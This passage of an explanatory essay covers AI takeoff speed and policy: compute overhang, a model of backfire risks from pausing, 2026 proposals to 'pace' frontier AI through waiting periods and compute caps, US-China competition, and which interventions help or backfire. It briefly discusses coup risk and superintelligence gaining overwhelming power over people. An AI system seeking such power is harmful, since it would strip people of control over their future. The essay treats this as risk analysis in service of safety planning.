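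Some of the differences between the scenarios come from this expected difference in speed. For example, a slower takeoff makes a coup harder. Taylor estimates that if the United States came to dominate, the risk of a coup there would be about 22% in the 2027 scenario and 7% in the 2045 one. But China's greater influence and the extra years of research come from the later date. A slow takeoff that began in 2027 would have neither, so the estimates in the 2045 column don't apply to slow takeoffs in general.

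The distinction between researchers and funders still applies. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's advice to prepare for a fast takeoff suits a researcher with a promising idea better than a foundation that can't spend its money in time.

### Trading time now for time later

In 2023, Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was AGI arriving soon, followed by a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes the case for this view, but neither of its authors fully believes it. The argument is that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely, though they grant that one after a long wait would be better still.

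The main reason is "overhang", meaning resources that could improve AI but that developers haven't used yet, such as money, chips or better algorithms. A large overhang allows a sudden jump once somebody uses it. Developers who use resources as they become available will reach AGI sooner, but they will leave less overhang for a jump. It might also have been easier to agree on a slowdown when there were only a few frontier companies, all of them Western.

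Time during takeoff may also be more useful than time before it, because researchers can experiment on powerful systems and governments usually respond to dangers they can see. One commenter estimated that a six-month pause before takeoff would shorten takeoff by about three months. The pause would not be worthwhile if a month during takeoff were more than twice as useful as a month before it. Another commenter estimated that it is ten times as useful for alignment research.

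A critic replied that "You can't just choose 'slow takeoff'" because the speed depends mostly on the technology. A company can make AGI arrive sooner more easily than it can slow the takeoff that follows, so it could give up time before takeoff without making the takeoff any slower.

Using up one overhang may also leave a larger one elsewhere. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* assumes that takeoff begins when spending, hardware and software have together raised AI to a fixed level. If more of that rise comes from spending, less comes from software, so automated researchers have more software improvements left to find during takeoff. A bigger training computer can also run more copies of those researchers.

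When developers in the model used up the spending overhang three times as fast before takeoff, the peak speed rose from 24 to 52 factors of ten a year. Without the extra copies, it rose only from 25.5 to 28. The result depends heavily on how useful the copies are, and the author warned that the model might overestimate their effect. A commenter also objected that the spending overhang grows every year as the world makes more chips, which makes early spending more useful than the model implies.

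In the same model, a pause in software research would leave more improvements for AI to find later. That is a reason to worry about pausing, unless people used the time to make the later acceleration safer.

### Speed limits proposed in 2026

By 2026, some people who thought time late in AI development was more valuable than early time wanted to slow development down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because studying alignment in such weak models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

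In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. But in November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice.

Later that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for a legal requirement that companies wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Amodei still opposes a complete pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

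The wait would delay superintelligence by much less than a year. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delay is short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait beyond 60 days, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months.

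Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that waiting 60 to 90 days would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The interval between them would therefore grow by only about 1.5 to 3 months. Both analyses use models from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, so neither independently supports the other.

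Limiting computing power might have more effect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies use at most 15% of their computing power to develop more capable AI, with independent auditors checking compliance. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They doubt that a year would be enough, and want governments to use it to negotiate a more durable agreement. Otherwise the cap could create an overhang of its own. If it ended and the research share returned to 60%, developers would suddenly have four times as much computing power for research.

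#### Can one country slow down alone?

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes such an agreement, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Countries limit growth to one doubling a year by capping computing power and trading permits to use it. According to Rodriguez and Cox, its authors give this plan or something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

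Parrack (2026) is more optimistic about a US slowdown in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, because the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Even if American companies used only 15% of theirs for research and China used all of its own, the American companies together would have 1.35 times as much for research. But if three companies split that equally, each would have only 0.45 times China's total, so China could overtake them by pooling its chips.

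A slowdown in America might also slow China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal.

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that countries or companies might agree on a maximum yearly rate of growth in AI capability. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A speed limit gives people longer to prepare, but AI can eventually become as powerful as it would have without the limit. A limit on capability could prevent a system from gaining overwhelming power, even if progress up to the limit were fast.

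### Work that helps in any takeoff

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes making AI safer, evaluating its risks and restraining its development when necessary. Evaluating risks is useful at any takeoff speed, and good measurements of AI progress also help people decide what to do next. If they showed that research was accelerating sharply, for example, researchers could drop projects that need ten years to produce results.

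IFP looks for policies that would be worth having even if automated research never caused a dramatic acceleration. Better defenses against disease, for example, would save lives in a pandemic even if AI stopped improving. Its 23 recommendations also include more openness about automated research, at least $84 million a year for the federal center that evaluates AI, and better defenses against cyberattacks.

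IFP also wants to develop technology for checking whether countries and companies keep their agreements about AI. Rivals could use it to negotiate a slowdown before a fast takeoff, or to make agreements last through a slow one. This work has to start early because the equipment must be built before inspectors can use it.

People who disagree about takeoff could agree now on what would justify slowing it. Under IFP's version of pacing, companies would have incentives to move resources away from dangerous automated research only if that research crossed a threshold set in advance. They could use the resources for safety work or new applications. Someone who thinks research will never reach the threshold has little reason to object, because they expect the rule to have almost no effect.

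*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that people could start building AI tools for negotiation and judging evidence, so that the tools are already in use when takeoff begins. Work on the near future can also be useful later. MacAskill and Taylor note that researchers who prepare for early automation can move on to other problems if it doesn't come.

### Work that can backfire

Some work is merely wasted if the expected takeoff doesn't happen. Outreach to high-school students won't do much for a transition in 2027, and neither will supporting a junior politician who might hold high office in 2040. Such work uses money and time but doesn't make an early transition more dangerous.

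Some work can help in one kind of takeoff and do harm in another. IFP recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend America's lead over China. In a fast takeoff, a longer lead could give an American project time to be careful. In a slow takeoff with several powers, the same controls might make China more hostile and less willing to agree to limits that both countries need. A longer lead also makes it more likely that one country will dominate, which is safe only if the people in charge use that power tolerably well.

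Publishing powerful models creates a similar problem. According to the backfire model, a strong open-source community could slow the eventual takeoff by finding software improvements early. But during a slow takeoff, published models could give criminals better tools before defenders are ready.

The choice of policy should account for expected harm as well as expected benefit. Suppose a policy raises the chance of success by 4 percentage points in a fast takeoff and lowers it by 1.5 points in a slow one. If the probability of a fast takeoff is 0.2 and that of a slow one is 0.8, the expected benefit is 0.8 points and the expected harm is 1.2 points, so the policy lowers the overall chance of success by 0.4 points.

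It also matters whether people can change course later. A government can relax chip controls if takeoff turns out to be slow, although some of the hostility they caused may remain. A developer can't take back a model after publishing it, so it should be surer of its forecast first.
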